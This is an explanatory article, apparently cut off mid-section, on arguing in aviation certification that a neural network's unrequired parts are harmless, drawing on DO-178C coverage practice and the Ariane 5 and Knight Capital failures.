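# Innocuity arguments for neural networks: showing that the parts a specification does not require are harmless

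## What an innocuity argument has to show

An innocuity argument has to show that whatever a product contains beyond what its specification asks for has no unacceptable impact. It is part of a safety case, the organised reasoning and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The term comes from aircraft certification, where innocuity is one of three properties that a group convened by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said a product should have before it goes on an aircraft. The argument is harder to make for neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples, because they usually contain a good deal that no specification mentions.

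Suppose a manufacturer buys a vision network that its supplier trained to find runways, read taxiway signs, and spot vehicles, birds and other aircraft. The manufacturer installs it only to measure the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway centreline after touchdown and pass that angle to the autopilot. The network does well in tests, but the official who has to approve the installation asks what the rest of it can do. The sign-reading part still runs on the same processor, and much of the internal calculation is shared by every task, so a sign beside the runway could conceivably change the measured angle. Good test scores do not rule this out, because they cover only the pictures the testers chose.

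### The three properties

The group called its statements the Overarching Properties. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, the NASA memorandum that defines them, assumes that they are jointly sufficient: a product cannot truly have all three and still have a flaw that ought to keep it off an aircraft. Slightly reworded, they are:

- Intent: the defined intended behavior is a correct and complete record of the desired behavior.
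- Correctness: the implementation is correct with respect to the defined intended behavior, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined intended behavior does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The desired behavior is everything the stakeholders, including safety staff and regulators, need the product to do and to avoid doing. The defined intended behavior is the written record of those needs, typically a set of requirements. Holloway explains that the group deliberately avoided familiar words such as "requirements" and "verification" because engineers tend to skip a definition when they think they already know the term.

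Holloway admits that nobody has proved that Intent, Correctness and Innocuity are sufficient. His evidence is an open challenge to doubters, dating from 2016, to describe a product that has all three properties and still deserves rejection. By 2019, none had described one. If the three are sufficient, Innocuity has to cover any danger from something outside the record, because Intent and Correctness concern only what the record contains.

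### Reading the Innocuity statement

Holloway defines the implementation as the item, or combination of related items, for which the applicant seeks approval, and an item as a hardware or software element with bounded and well-defined interfaces, so "any part" can mean a circuit, a subroutine or a table of numbers. The applicant decides where the boundary of the submitted product runs, but a constraint attached to the properties requires the safety assessment to address everything inside it. For bought-in components that nobody can analyse directly, the assessment may instead identify limits on them. Holloway illustrates the constraint with a mistake about Innocuity, in which someone looks at the unneeded parts in isolation and ignores how they interact with the parts the product needs. This mistake would be easy to make with the vision network, because the sign-reading output may be harmless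 on its own while the calculation it shares with the angle output could cause problems.

Whether part of a network is required depends on the written record of requirements as well as on the network. More of the same network is unrequired when the record requires only an angle than when it also requires sign reading. A function that everyone on the project likes but nobody wrote down counts as unrequired, and the applicant must either add it to the record, where Correctness then applies to it, or argue that it is harmless. If the record is vague, two engineers may honestly disagree about whether it requires a given part.

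An "unacceptable impact" is one that compromises the safety assessment. In that assessment, engineers systematically identify failure conditions, classify their severity, and show that the product meets the resulting safety objectives. They also look for common causes that could defeat several protections together, and add requirements where the design needs them. A failure condition is a condition that affects the aircraft or its occupants and that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. Because contributing is enough, an unneeded part has an unacceptable impact if it makes one of the identified conditions more likely or worse than the engineers assumed, even if it would not cause an accident by itself.

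The severity of the failure conditions also sets the development assurance level (DAL), a grade from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. A higher grade requires more rigorous evidence. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical network that does much the same job as the one in the example above, and assumed level A to test their arguments as hard as possible. Their earlier case was a level D product whose failure would have had minor consequences. The text of the properties explicitly ties rigour to the level only for Intent. Holloway expects the same scaling to apply to Correctness and Innocuity, and offers a rewording in case it does not.

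The statement of Innocuity lacks the qualifier "under foreseeable operating conditions", which the statement of Correctness includes. The safety assessment itself works from an operational context, so the omission should not be read as a demand for proof over every imaginable circumstance. It is consistent with how Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025) divides the work for machine learning. The requirements state how well a network must handle unseen inputs, so that belongs to Intent. Checking that the network handles them that well belongs to Correctness. What happens when an input falls outside the tested bounds altogether belongs to Innocuity, because in many applications nobody can put a boundary around the inputs.

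An applicant must show that the surplus has no unacceptable impact, which is weaker than showing that it has no influence at all. Suppose the sign-reading part delays the angle by two milliseconds and the safety assessment allows for fifty. The product can still have Innocuity despite this measurable delay. The same is true if a sign moves the reported angle by a hundredth of a degree and the autopilot tolerates half a degree. Proving that the surplus cannot affect the output at all is more than the statement requires on that point, but it is sometimes easier than arguing over tolerances.

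Under the weaker duty, an applicant who calls an influence tolerable needs a tolerance from the safety assessment, a trustworthy bound on the influence, and the authority's agreement that the bound is within the tolerance. Holloway thinks agreement will often come easily, and points to existing methods of rating hazards for cases where it does not. He was writing about products in general, and for a neural network the bound looks harder to obtain than the agreement. Influences that are tolerable alone can also add up to an intolerable total. For example, ten unneeded parts that each add ten milliseconds of delay would together exceed an allowance of fifty.

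### Where the surplus comes from

Holloway gives two reasons why the properties do not simply forbid a product from containing anything its specification does not require.

The first is reuse. Companies build products from items that they or others developed earlier, and often need only part of an item. Innocuity lets them use the whole item if they can show that the unneeded parts do not compromise the safety assessment. The vision network in the example is one such case. In conventional software, this kind of reuse leaves code that traces to no requirement, or code that is present by design but not meant to run. Aviation has long-standing rules for both.

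Holloway's other reason is what the industry calls derived requirements. Despite their name, these do not come from refining a higher-level requirement, but from a decision made during development. Paul and colleagues give an example from their runway system, that the training data must include artificially varied images that exercise all known, non-adversarial variations of the input that could affect the output. This requirement follows from the decision to use a trained network, not from a request by a pilot or airline, and the team links it to a specific hazard, a dangerously misleading steering correction. Derived requirements should go into the desired behavior, and safety staff should review them. Innocuity is a further check for anything that a development decision brought in and the review missed.

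Training also produces surplus behaviour that fits neither description well, because the team neither bought it along with something else nor decided to include it. A network trained from scratch for one task can still pick up responses that nobody specified, such as relying on tyre marks to find the centreline.

### How far the properties are independent

A product can have one of the properties and lack another. Holloway's example is a product with Intent and Innocuity but without Correctness. The record captures what the stakeholders want and the product does nothing harmful, but the implementation is wrong in some respect. Suppose the record requires the runway network to refresh its angle twenty times a second and it manages only eighteen. The network lacks Correctness, but it still has Innocuity if its unneeded parts cannot do any damage. A network can also meet every requirement but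 lack Innocuity because it occasionally floods a shared data link with messages that nobody asked for.

Something close to Holloway's example has come up in practice. Daw and Holloway list a case study of a network that monitors the health of a battery in the backup power supply for an aircraft's recorder. The team established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because of doubts about how representative the data were. A network can have a property that a team fails to demonstrate, so the case shows that the arguments are independent more than it shows that the properties are.

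A product needs all three properties for approval. Holloway allows one possible exception, for products with no function that could affect safety, but counters that such a product has Innocuity trivially, so nothing is lost by requiring it. Applicants can work on the properties in any order, including Innocuity first, though in practice work on Innocuity needs to refer to a record of intended behaviour and a safety assessment.

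### From criteria to arguments

The properties originated at an invitation-only workshop that the FAA sponsored in December 2015. (Daw and Holloway give the date as December 2005, evidently a mistake, since the follow-up meetings they list took place in April and July 2016.) The aim was to condense the existing assurance objectives for software, hardware and mixed systems into a small set, first called "meta-objectives". The group presented its three properties publicly in September 2016 in Richardson, Texas, where reactions ranged from anger to enthusiasm.

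The group then spent most of 2017 and 2018 on criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties, trying some that apply to the product directly and others that apply to the developer's processes. In the summer of 2018, case studies by RESSAC, a European research project, found deficiencies in both approaches. The group dropped its plan to publish the properties and criteria together, and settled the text of the properties in April 2019. For evaluation, it turned to a different method, in which the applicant writes an explicit argument and the authority judges it.

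Daw and Holloway explain that a checklist works only when industry and regulators already agree on the objectives, so that the applicant and the authority only have to negotiate which activities will meet them. For a new technology there is no such agreement, so the applicant must propose and justify the objectives too. Späth, Varchev, Staudacher and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, add that written arguments let an authority compare what different applicants propose for similar technology and learn which practices are good. They tried the properties on three published uses of machine learning: a landing guidance system, a collision avoidance system and an engine monitor.

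An argument in this sense has the fixed structure described in Wasson and Holloway's (2022) *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*. The conclusion, or claim, is the statement the writer wants the audience to believe. Premises are statements the writer thinks the audience already believes. The reasoning is why the premises should lead the audience to the conclusion. A defeater is a reason to doubt a premise, or the step from the premises to the conclusion. If the audience does not yet accept a premise, that premise becomes the conclusion of a further argument, and so on down to evidence that a qualified person can inspect, such as a test report that follows an approved test plan. Wasson and Holloway warn that such structures stop being useful for negotiation somewhere between tens of linked arguments and a few hundred, when the people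 involved can no longer keep track of the storyline.

Their worked example is a hypothetical subsystem, built with machine learning, that chooses avoidance manoeuvres for a small uncrewed aircraft. The claim is that the subsystem has Innocuity. The reasoning is simply the definition of Innocuity, and it yields three premises:

1. The developers have identified every part of the implementation that the defined intended behavior does not require.
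2. They have identified the impact of those parts.
3. That impact is acceptable.

The premises build on one another. Nobody can judge an impact without knowing what it is, or know it without first dividing the implementation correctly into needed and unneeded parts. The rest of the argument therefore depends on the list of parts, and the most damaging defeater is a part missing from that list. For the vision network, a list that includes "sign reading" and "bird detection" might look complete and still omit an unplanned sensitivity to wet tarmac.

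Wasson and Holloway also mention RESSAC's proposal for avoiding the list. If the developers formally prove that the whole implementation is correct with respect to complete, formally specified requirements, then no extraneous part can do anything unacceptable, and they don't need to separate such parts out. This is sound in theory, but a team that could write complete formal requirements for a task like finding the runway in a picture would have much less reason to train a network. Paul and colleagues avoid the list by arguing from failure conditions instead, on the grounds that engineers cannot always identify the parts of a network and trace them to requirements.

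### Standing with regulators, and parallels elsewhere

The properties are not FAA policy. Holloway presents them as a supplement to existing guidance such as DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, and says that nobody who prefers the existing path will have to leave it. An earlier report from the same research project as Paul and colleagues' report, also sponsored by the FAA, said that agencies "are evaluating" the properties as an alternative means of compliance, meaning another way to show that a product meets the regulations. In July 2026 Paul and colleagues wrote that the FAA and NASA were still considering them as a foundation for one, and their report states that it is not FAA policy. A search found no FAA advisory circular or policy statement on the properties, though one may exist. News that the FAA has accepted a set of standards tends to be easy to find. For example, Ryan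 (2026), in *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*, reported that it had accepted standards covering stall behaviour, aircraft structures and electrical systems.

The FAA deals with neural networks case by case. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes its use of issue papers, in which the applicant and the authority settle how a novel feature will comply. Collins Aerospace obtained one for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, a level D function. Being only one component of a larger system did not lower the network's assurance level. An applicant wanting to use an innocuity argument today would presumably have to propose it in an issue paper. The argument might cover only the network, since Paul and colleagues assume a hybrid system in which the surrounding conventional software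 and hardware can follow the established standards.

Daw and Holloway argue that the properties are mostly not specific to aircraft, and they find counterparts to Innocuity in three other industries. In the car industry, the SOTIF standard covers hazards that arise from insufficient specifications or the limits of the operating environment, even when a system works as designed. Railway standards (EN 50128 and EN 50129) require safety in the presence of faults, failures and misuse, through measures such as fail-safe design and defensive coding. For medical devices, ISO 14971 covers unintended behaviours and the risk that remains after controls, and surveillance continues once the product is on the market. These counterparts are looser than the ones they find for Intent and Correctness. As Daw and Holloway describe them, the other standards address unintended harm from the system as a whole,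 and none singles out the parts that no requirement calls for. An engineer who borrows from them will find more help with assessing harm than with identifying those parts.

### What a feed-forward network is

*What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that programmers define how traditional software should respond to specific inputs, whereas engineers train a machine-learning model to find statistical relationships in large collections of data. A feed-forward network is the simplest common kind of neural network. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a camera image, passes them through a series of layers in one direction, and produces one or more numbers, such as an angle.

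Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and adds one more number, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then applies a fixed function to z, very commonly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a unit might have two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and bias −0.5. For the inputs 1 and 0.5, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the unit outputs 1. For the inputs 0 and 1, the sum is −1.5, so the unit outputs 0 and contributes nothing to the next layer, although the processor has still done the arithmetic.

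Training sets the weights and biases. In supervised learning, the usual method for the aviation uses described here, developers run the network on inputs with known answers, measure how far its outputs are from those answers, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many thousands of times and then freeze the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's first approvals will concentrate on frozen networks and leave aside systems that keep learning in flight. Freezing helps the innocuity argument because the network being examined stays the same.

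A network that feeds a greyscale image of 100 by 100 points into a first layer of 128 units needs 1.28 million weights for that layer alone, and no individual weight is labelled with its purpose. In the vision network bought for many tasks, the outputs for the runway angle and taxiway signs both depend on the same early layers, whose weights were trained for both tasks together. An engineer can easily delete the sign-reading output, but whatever the early layers learned about signs will remain.

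## How conventional software handles code that no requirement asks for

Conventional software also contains code that no requirement asks for, and the aviation industry has a settled procedure for handling it. Under DO-178C, engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it, run tests based on the requirements, measure which code those tests executed, and then account for any code that did not run. An innocuity argument requires a complete list of the unneeded parts, and this procedure comes close to producing one.

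### Tracing and coverage

Developers of airborne software write requirements in tiers. High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further information. Developers also keep trace data, a record of which requirement led to which code. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to how the current standard differs from the previous one, explains that these links must now work in both directions. Developers can then find code that no requirement asks for by tracing from code back to requirements, and find requirements that nobody implemented by tracing the other way.

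When engineers find code that no requirement asks for, the standard allows them to write a derived requirement for it afterwards. But the developers must explain why the requirement exists and give both the requirement and the explanation to the safety staff. This makes it harder to justify the code with paperwork alone.

Tracing relies on human judgement, and a reviewer may link a forty-line routine to a requirement that explains only thirty of its lines. Structural coverage is a more mechanical check. The developers run the tests and record which parts of the code the tests exercised. How thorough the tests must be depends on the assurance level:

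| Criterion | What the tests must do | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Execute every statement | A, B, C |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | A, B |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself | A |

A decision is a point where the program chooses between paths, and a condition is one of the true-or-false statements that make up the decision. Suppose a program acts only if the wheels are on the ground and the speed is below 80 knots. Decision coverage needs one test in which the program acts and one in which it does not. MC/DC needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. If the second condition were true whenever the first was, engineers could not construct the last test, and they would learn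 that the second condition has no effect on the decision.

At levels A to C, engineers also check how well the tests exercised the data and control signals that pass between components, through which an unneeded component could affect a needed one. At level D the standard requires no structural coverage, so unneeded code can more easily go unnoticed.

Only tests based on requirements count towards coverage, including the robustness tests that feed the software abnormal inputs. If tests written from the code also counted, a tester could easily devise an input that reaches an unexplained line, and coverage would rise to 100% without anyone learning why the line is there. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), the goal of structural coverage analysis is to show that the requirements-based tests are adequate, or to help improve them.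 Finding unneeded code is, on that account, a by-product. If the tests cover all the requirements and a line still has not run, the line probably serves no requirement.

At level A, developers must also look for code that the programmers did not write and verify it separately. Compilers and linkers, the tools that turn source code into machine instructions, sometimes add instructions that do not correspond directly to anything in the source, such as a check that a position in a list exists.

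### What to do with code that did not run

NASA's software engineering handbook gives four explanations for code that the tests did not execute. Sometimes the code implements an existing requirement but has no test, so the developers write one. Sometimes the code does something essential that no requirement covers, so they add a requirement and a test. In the other two cases, the code is extraneous or deactivated.

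Extraneous code is code that traces to no requirement. It includes dead code, which exists because of a development error and cannot run in any configuration the aircraft uses. Under DO-178C, developers should remove extraneous code, analyse the effect of removing it, and decide how much to reverify. They may leave it in the source only if they can show that it is not in the executable program, for example because the compiler drops it, and have procedures to keep it out of later versions. Even then, somebody still has to maintain it, as NASA points out in its advice on dead code.

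Developers include deactivated code on purpose, for example when they reuse a library or build one program for several types of aircraft. NASA also mentions features for testing. For example, some memory detects and corrects its own errors, which are extremely difficult to produce on demand, so developers may include a command that creates them to check how the software responds. The command has no use in normal operation.

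Under DO-178C, deactivated code is intentional, so it should trace to a requirement, but Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, describes it as code that traces to no requirement for the current system. Both can be true if the requirement belongs to another configuration or an earlier product. Rapita's description is more useful for an innocuity argument, because deactivated code counts as an unneeded part of the current product even if its trace data are perfect.

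The developers must identify deactivated code when they plan the project, and design a mechanism that stops it from running inadvertently. They generally have to develop it like the rest of the code. If it runs in some other approved configuration, they test it in that configuration. If it never runs in any configuration, the standard may let them develop it at a lower assurance level or verify it less, but they must show by analysis and testing that they have prevented, isolated or eliminated every way it could run by accident. Isolation leaves some room to argue that running it by accident would do no harm.

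### A worked example

Suppose the following routine turns an angle into a steering command, both in degrees:

```
 1  function steering(angle, rig)
 2      command = 2 * angle
 3      if rig == 7 then
 4          command = -command
 5      end if
 6      if command > 10 then
 7          command = 10
 8      end if
 9      if command < -10 then
10          command = -10
11      end if
12      return command
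```

Its two requirements are that the command must be twice the angle and must never exceed 10 degrees in either direction. The number `rig` identifies the equipment the computer is connected to, and is 0 on an aircraft. Rig 7 is a laboratory bench where someone once mounted the steering motor backwards.

The testers write three tests from the requirements, with angles of 3, 8 and −8 and `rig` at 0. The routine correctly returns 6, 10 and −10. Eight lines contain executable statements (the others only mark where a block begins or ends), and the tests run seven of them, so statement coverage is 87.5%. The tests produce five of the six possible outcomes of the three decisions. MC/DC adds nothing here because each decision has only one condition. Both measures show that line 4 never ran.

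The engineers then look for a requirement that mentions the bench, and find none. If nobody uses the bench any more, they can delete lines 3 to 5, along with the `rig` input if no other code uses it, and run the tests again. The same three tests then execute all six remaining statements.

If the laboratory still needs the bench, the engineers can write a requirement for the reversal and treat lines 3 to 5 as deactivated code. They would then need a mechanism that keeps `rig` from becoming 7 in flight, such as storing it in memory that the flight software cannot write to, and evidence that the mechanism works. They could not plausibly argue that activating the code by accident would be harmless, because the aircraft would steer 6 degrees right when it needed to steer 6 degrees left. They could easily make that argument if line 4 only switched on a lamp.

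Coverage exposes line 4 only because no test ran it. Suppose a statement after line 2 copied the angle to a maintenance log that nobody had asked for. All three tests would execute it, coverage would look normal, and the engineers could find the statement only by tracing the code back to the requirements.

### Ariane 5: a function that ran when nobody needed it

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to software that had no purpose after lift-off.

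The software was part of the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movements. Before launch, an alignment function works out which way is down and which way is north, assuming the rocket is standing still. Normal alignment takes 45 minutes or more. On earlier models of Ariane, the developers let the function run for 50 seconds after the system entered flight mode, so that a late hold in the countdown would not force the crew to restart the alignment. This helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the software would stay the same as on Ariane 4. As a result, the function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

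One of its internal values depended on horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. The value was too large to fit when the software converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The developers had identified seven variables at risk of such an overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below a target of 80%, and reasoned that these variables were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

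The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The back-up unit shut down 36.7 seconds after the ignition command, and the active unit, which ran identical software, followed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Structural coverage would not have flagged the alignment function, because any realistic test of the countdown executes it. The missing step was to trace the code to the requirements of Ariane 5 and check when in the flight each function was needed. A trace to the Ariane 4 requirement would have shown no problem. The Board recommended switching the function off immediately after lift-off and gave the more general rule that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed".

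If the project had had a reason to keep the function running, it would have needed to analyse the function's impact under Ariane 5 conditions. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight would have exposed the fault. An assessment of the alignment result alone might still have missed the danger, because the damage came from shutting down a processor that also ran software the rocket needed.

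### Knight Capital: a routine that nobody removed

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described its failure in the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The program contained a routine called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

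Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused Power Peg's old activation flag for the new code. A technician then forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

On 1 August 2012, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. The trades covered 397 million shares, and Knight lost over $460 million. While trying to fix the problem, its staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

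Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have prevented the losses. Because Knight kept the routine, it needed the precautions that DO-178C requires for deactivated code, especially a reliable way to prevent activation. The main barrier was that nobody set the flag, and Knight removed that barrier when it reused the flag. Knight also needed to retest the routine after the 2005 change, which had made the dormant code far more dangerous. The SEC adds that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses. An inventory of unneeded code is of little use if the machine runs different software from what the engineers examined.

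Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, as the SEC (2013) announced, and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### An innocuity argument for conventional software

Several teams have tried the Overarching Properties on software without machine learning. Daw and Holloway list a retrospective argument for SAFEGUARD, a system that keeps drones inside a permitted area, and a comparison of what the controller for an aircraft's auxiliary power unit would need at levels A and D. They also list a compiler that spreads a program over several processor cores, for which Innocuity meant having no side effects.

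In *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, Daw, Beecher and colleagues give an innocuity argument for a physical model on board a drone, which estimates how the drone will move so that the controller can steer it away from obstacles. Tracing each line of code to a requirement is of little use here, because there are no meaningful requirements for the intermediate values in the calculation. Instead, the team specifies how closely the outputs must match those of a slower, more accurate model that does not run on the drone.

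To argue for Innocuity, the team started by assuming that the model did nothing outside its defined intended behavior. It then looked for defeaters, and turned them into premises that answer them. In slightly simplified form, there are six:

1. Known problems that remain open in the release count as behaviour that the record does not require.
2. The record covers the unexpected behaviours that follow from the chosen method of calculation, such as numerical instability.
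3. Regression and robustness testing uncovers any other unexpected behaviours that follow from implementation choices.
4. The safety assessment addresses all the open problems and unexpected behaviours.
5. The safety assessment concludes that they have no unacceptable impact.
6. The software does not use technologies that commonly cause unintended behaviour.

The second premise moves numerical instability into Correctness, so the innocuity argument has less to cover. Daw and colleagues acknowledge this flexibility in where to address a topic, and note that evaluators need an overview of the whole argument to find where each topic is covered.

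The third premise looks the weakest. Tests can reveal an unexpected behaviour, but tests that reveal none may have missed one. The published argument breaks one of its Correctness premises down to particular test documents, but does not do this for any of its Innocuity premises.

The sixth premise excludes externally developed libraries, off-the-shelf components, multi-tasking, multi-core processors, non-deterministic algorithms and machine learning. Daw and colleagues consider the argument valid without it, and include it to show evaluators that the team has considered these sources of trouble. It probably also strengthens the argument, because the third premise is easier to believe about deterministic code that the team wrote itself and runs on one core. Daw and colleagues mention that developers could also build such a model as a neural network, but the developers would then have to drop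 the sixth premise and find stronger support for the third.

### What the procedure takes for granted

The DO-178C procedure depends on three assumptions that are usually safe for conventional software.

Code divides into parts with clear boundaries. An engineer can delete lines 3 to 5 of a steering routine, for example, and predict what the remaining lines will do. The parts are never fully separate, since they may share a processor or a variable, but engineers can usually list what is shared and examine it.

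Each part must also have a stated purpose. A programmer wrote it for a reason, which is in a document or in somebody's memory. The reason may be out of date, as it was for Ariane 5, but an engineer can still compare it with what the current product needs.

Finally, the procedure assumes that code has no effect unless it runs. Line 4 can reverse a steering command only if it runs, so engineers who can guarantee that it never does need not study what it would do. Power Peg sat unused on Knight's servers for nine years and did no damage until the flag started it. This assumption helps little with a neural network, because the processor normally does the arithmetic for every unit on every input, and because MC/DC is either trivial or almost impossible to achieve, depending on the function that the units apply (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017, *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*).

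## Listing the unneeded parts of a neural-network system

A neural-network system consists of conventional software and a trained network, so engineers can list only some of its unneeded parts with the DO-178C procedure. The list needs four levels: the software that runs the network, the network's structure, its individual units and weights, and the behaviours it learned. Tracing to requirements works for the software and, mostly, for the structure. It fails for units and weights, and nobody can write a complete list of learned behaviours for a network that takes pictures as input.

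Suppose a team wants to use a camera in an aircraft's nose to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its angle to that line. The team starts from a published network that somebody else trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, including breeds of dog, vehicles and household objects. Its shared layers, which hold 23 million weights, turn each picture into 2,048 numbers. A final layer, called a head, turns those numbers into a score for each class. The team adds a second head that turns the same 2,048 numbers into the distance and angle, and trains the network further on pictures of runways.

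| Level of detail | What a part is | A possible unneeded part | Does it trace to a requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A routine or an option within it | A library routine that the network never calls | Yes, as in any program |
| Structure | A head, branch or layer | The 1,000-class head | Yes, if it has a purpose of its own |
| Units and weights | One unit or one number | A unit that responds only to fur | No |
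| Learned behaviours | A response to something in the input | A change in the angle when a dog crosses the runway | Only if the record covers that condition |

### The software that runs the network

The aircraft's computer needs a program to do the network's arithmetic. Teams often use a library with a separate routine, called an operator, for each kind of calculation a network might need. Suppose the library has 150 operators and the runway network uses eight. The other 142 go on the list of unneeded parts, along with unused options within the eight and any code the network doesn't need for reading files, managing memory or recording errors.

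The conventional procedure works well here. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, apply DO-178C unchanged to the conventional components around a network, such as the operating system. They also observe that the network's calculation consists of simple arithmetic, which programmers can implement directly from the trained network, perhaps with a written specification for a library of matrix operations. A multiplication routine therefore traces to a step in the network, but a speech-processing operator does not trace to any step. Structural coverage confirms this result, because the 142 operators do not run when testers give the system a picture.

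The team can delete those operators or keep them as deactivated code. If it keeps them, it should examine what prevents them from running. In many libraries, the file that stores the network also determines which operators the program calls, so a later update to that file could activate an operator that nobody has verified, much as Knight Capital's reused flag activated Power Peg. The team can avoid this by generating a program that contains only the eight operators.

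The list should describe the version of the network that runs on the aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, points out that this platform usually differs from the one on which developers built the network. Tools that convert a network for a new platform may merge layers or substitute operators. A list based on the training version could include parts that the conversion removed and miss parts that it added.

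### The network's structure

Structural parts are the pieces a designer would draw on a diagram. The list should also cover the steps before and after the network. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines a machine-learnt component as the implemented model together with the routines that prepare its data and process its responses. A leftover routine that crops portrait photographs would belong on the list for the runway system.

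The head that produces the distance and angle traces to the requirement for those numbers, but the 1,000-class head traces to no requirement. It contains 2,048 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 biases, or 2,049,000 numbers, compared with 4,098 in the head that the team needs. Coverage would not reveal that it is unneeded, because the processor calculates all 1,000 scores for every picture. The team has to find it by tracing, just as it has to for the unrequested maintenance log in the steering routine.

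Some other parts are useful only during training. A dropout layer randomly switches off units so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them, and after training it passes numbers through unchanged. An auxiliary head is an extra output partway through the network that gives the training procedure another error to correct. No requirement justifies having these parts on the aircraft, although a derived requirement could justify using them in training.

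Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, includes layers among the elements that do not trace to specific requirements. This is true of individual inner layers, since no requirement calls for fifty of them rather than forty. The team can trace the shared layers only as a block, but it can trace a head individually because someone can state the purpose of its output.

As with the sign-reading output, deleting the 1,000-class head would not remove what the shared layers learned from its task. The team needs the shared layers, so it can find any surplus in their 23 million weights only at a finer level of detail.

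### Why full coverage is easy and uninformative

A program might calculate one layer of the network like this:

```
1  for each unit
2      z = bias[unit]
3      for each input
4          z = z + weight[unit, input] * value[input]
5      if z > 0 then
6          output[unit] = z
7      else
8          output[unit] = 0
```

To process one picture, the program runs this loop for thousands of units. The sum z will almost certainly be positive for some units and negative for others, so one picture is enough to execute every statement and produce both outcomes of the decision on line 5. As in the steering routine, MC/DC adds no further requirement. A picture of a dog would achieve the same 100% coverage as a picture of a runway, and a network with random weights would achieve it too.

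Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. They conclude that developers can meet the DO-178C coverage objectives for a network, but need other activities to detect unintended functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that one test case can be enough for full coverage. Cofer adds that coverage cannot reveal a missing requirement or a shortage of training data. Coverage has these limits because data, not instructions, determine most of a trained component's behaviour, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021).

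Testers could try to make coverage more demanding by treating each ReLU unit's choice between zero and a positive output as a separate branch. Cheng and colleagues argue that this makes MC/DC intractable because the number of branching possibilities grows exponentially with the number of units. A layer of 128 units has 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, patterns of zero and positive outputs. But MC/DC as aviation defines it does not require every combination of separate decisions, so this figure describes the much harder job of testing every path. For MC/DC, testers would need to see each unit produce both a zero and a positive output, which is achievable for most units but does not explain what any of them is for.

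### Individual units and weights

A training algorithm set the weights, so no programmer can explain them. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map the weights' values to specific functions.

The difficulty is partly mathematical, because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and bias −0.5 outputs 1 for the inputs 1 and 0.5. If the next layer multiplies this output by 3, the result is 3. Doubling the two weights and the bias makes the unit output 2, and changing the 3 to 1.5 keeps the result at 3. The same holds for every other input, because doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output. A requirement about the angle therefore cannot determine whether the first weight should be 2 or 4.

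Whether the network needs a unit can also depend on the other units. Suppose training produces two identical copies of this unit, and the next layer multiplies each by 1.5. If the team deletes either copy, the result falls from 3 to 1.5, so each copy appears necessary. But one copy would be enough if the team also changed its multiplier to 3.

#### Making the network its own requirement

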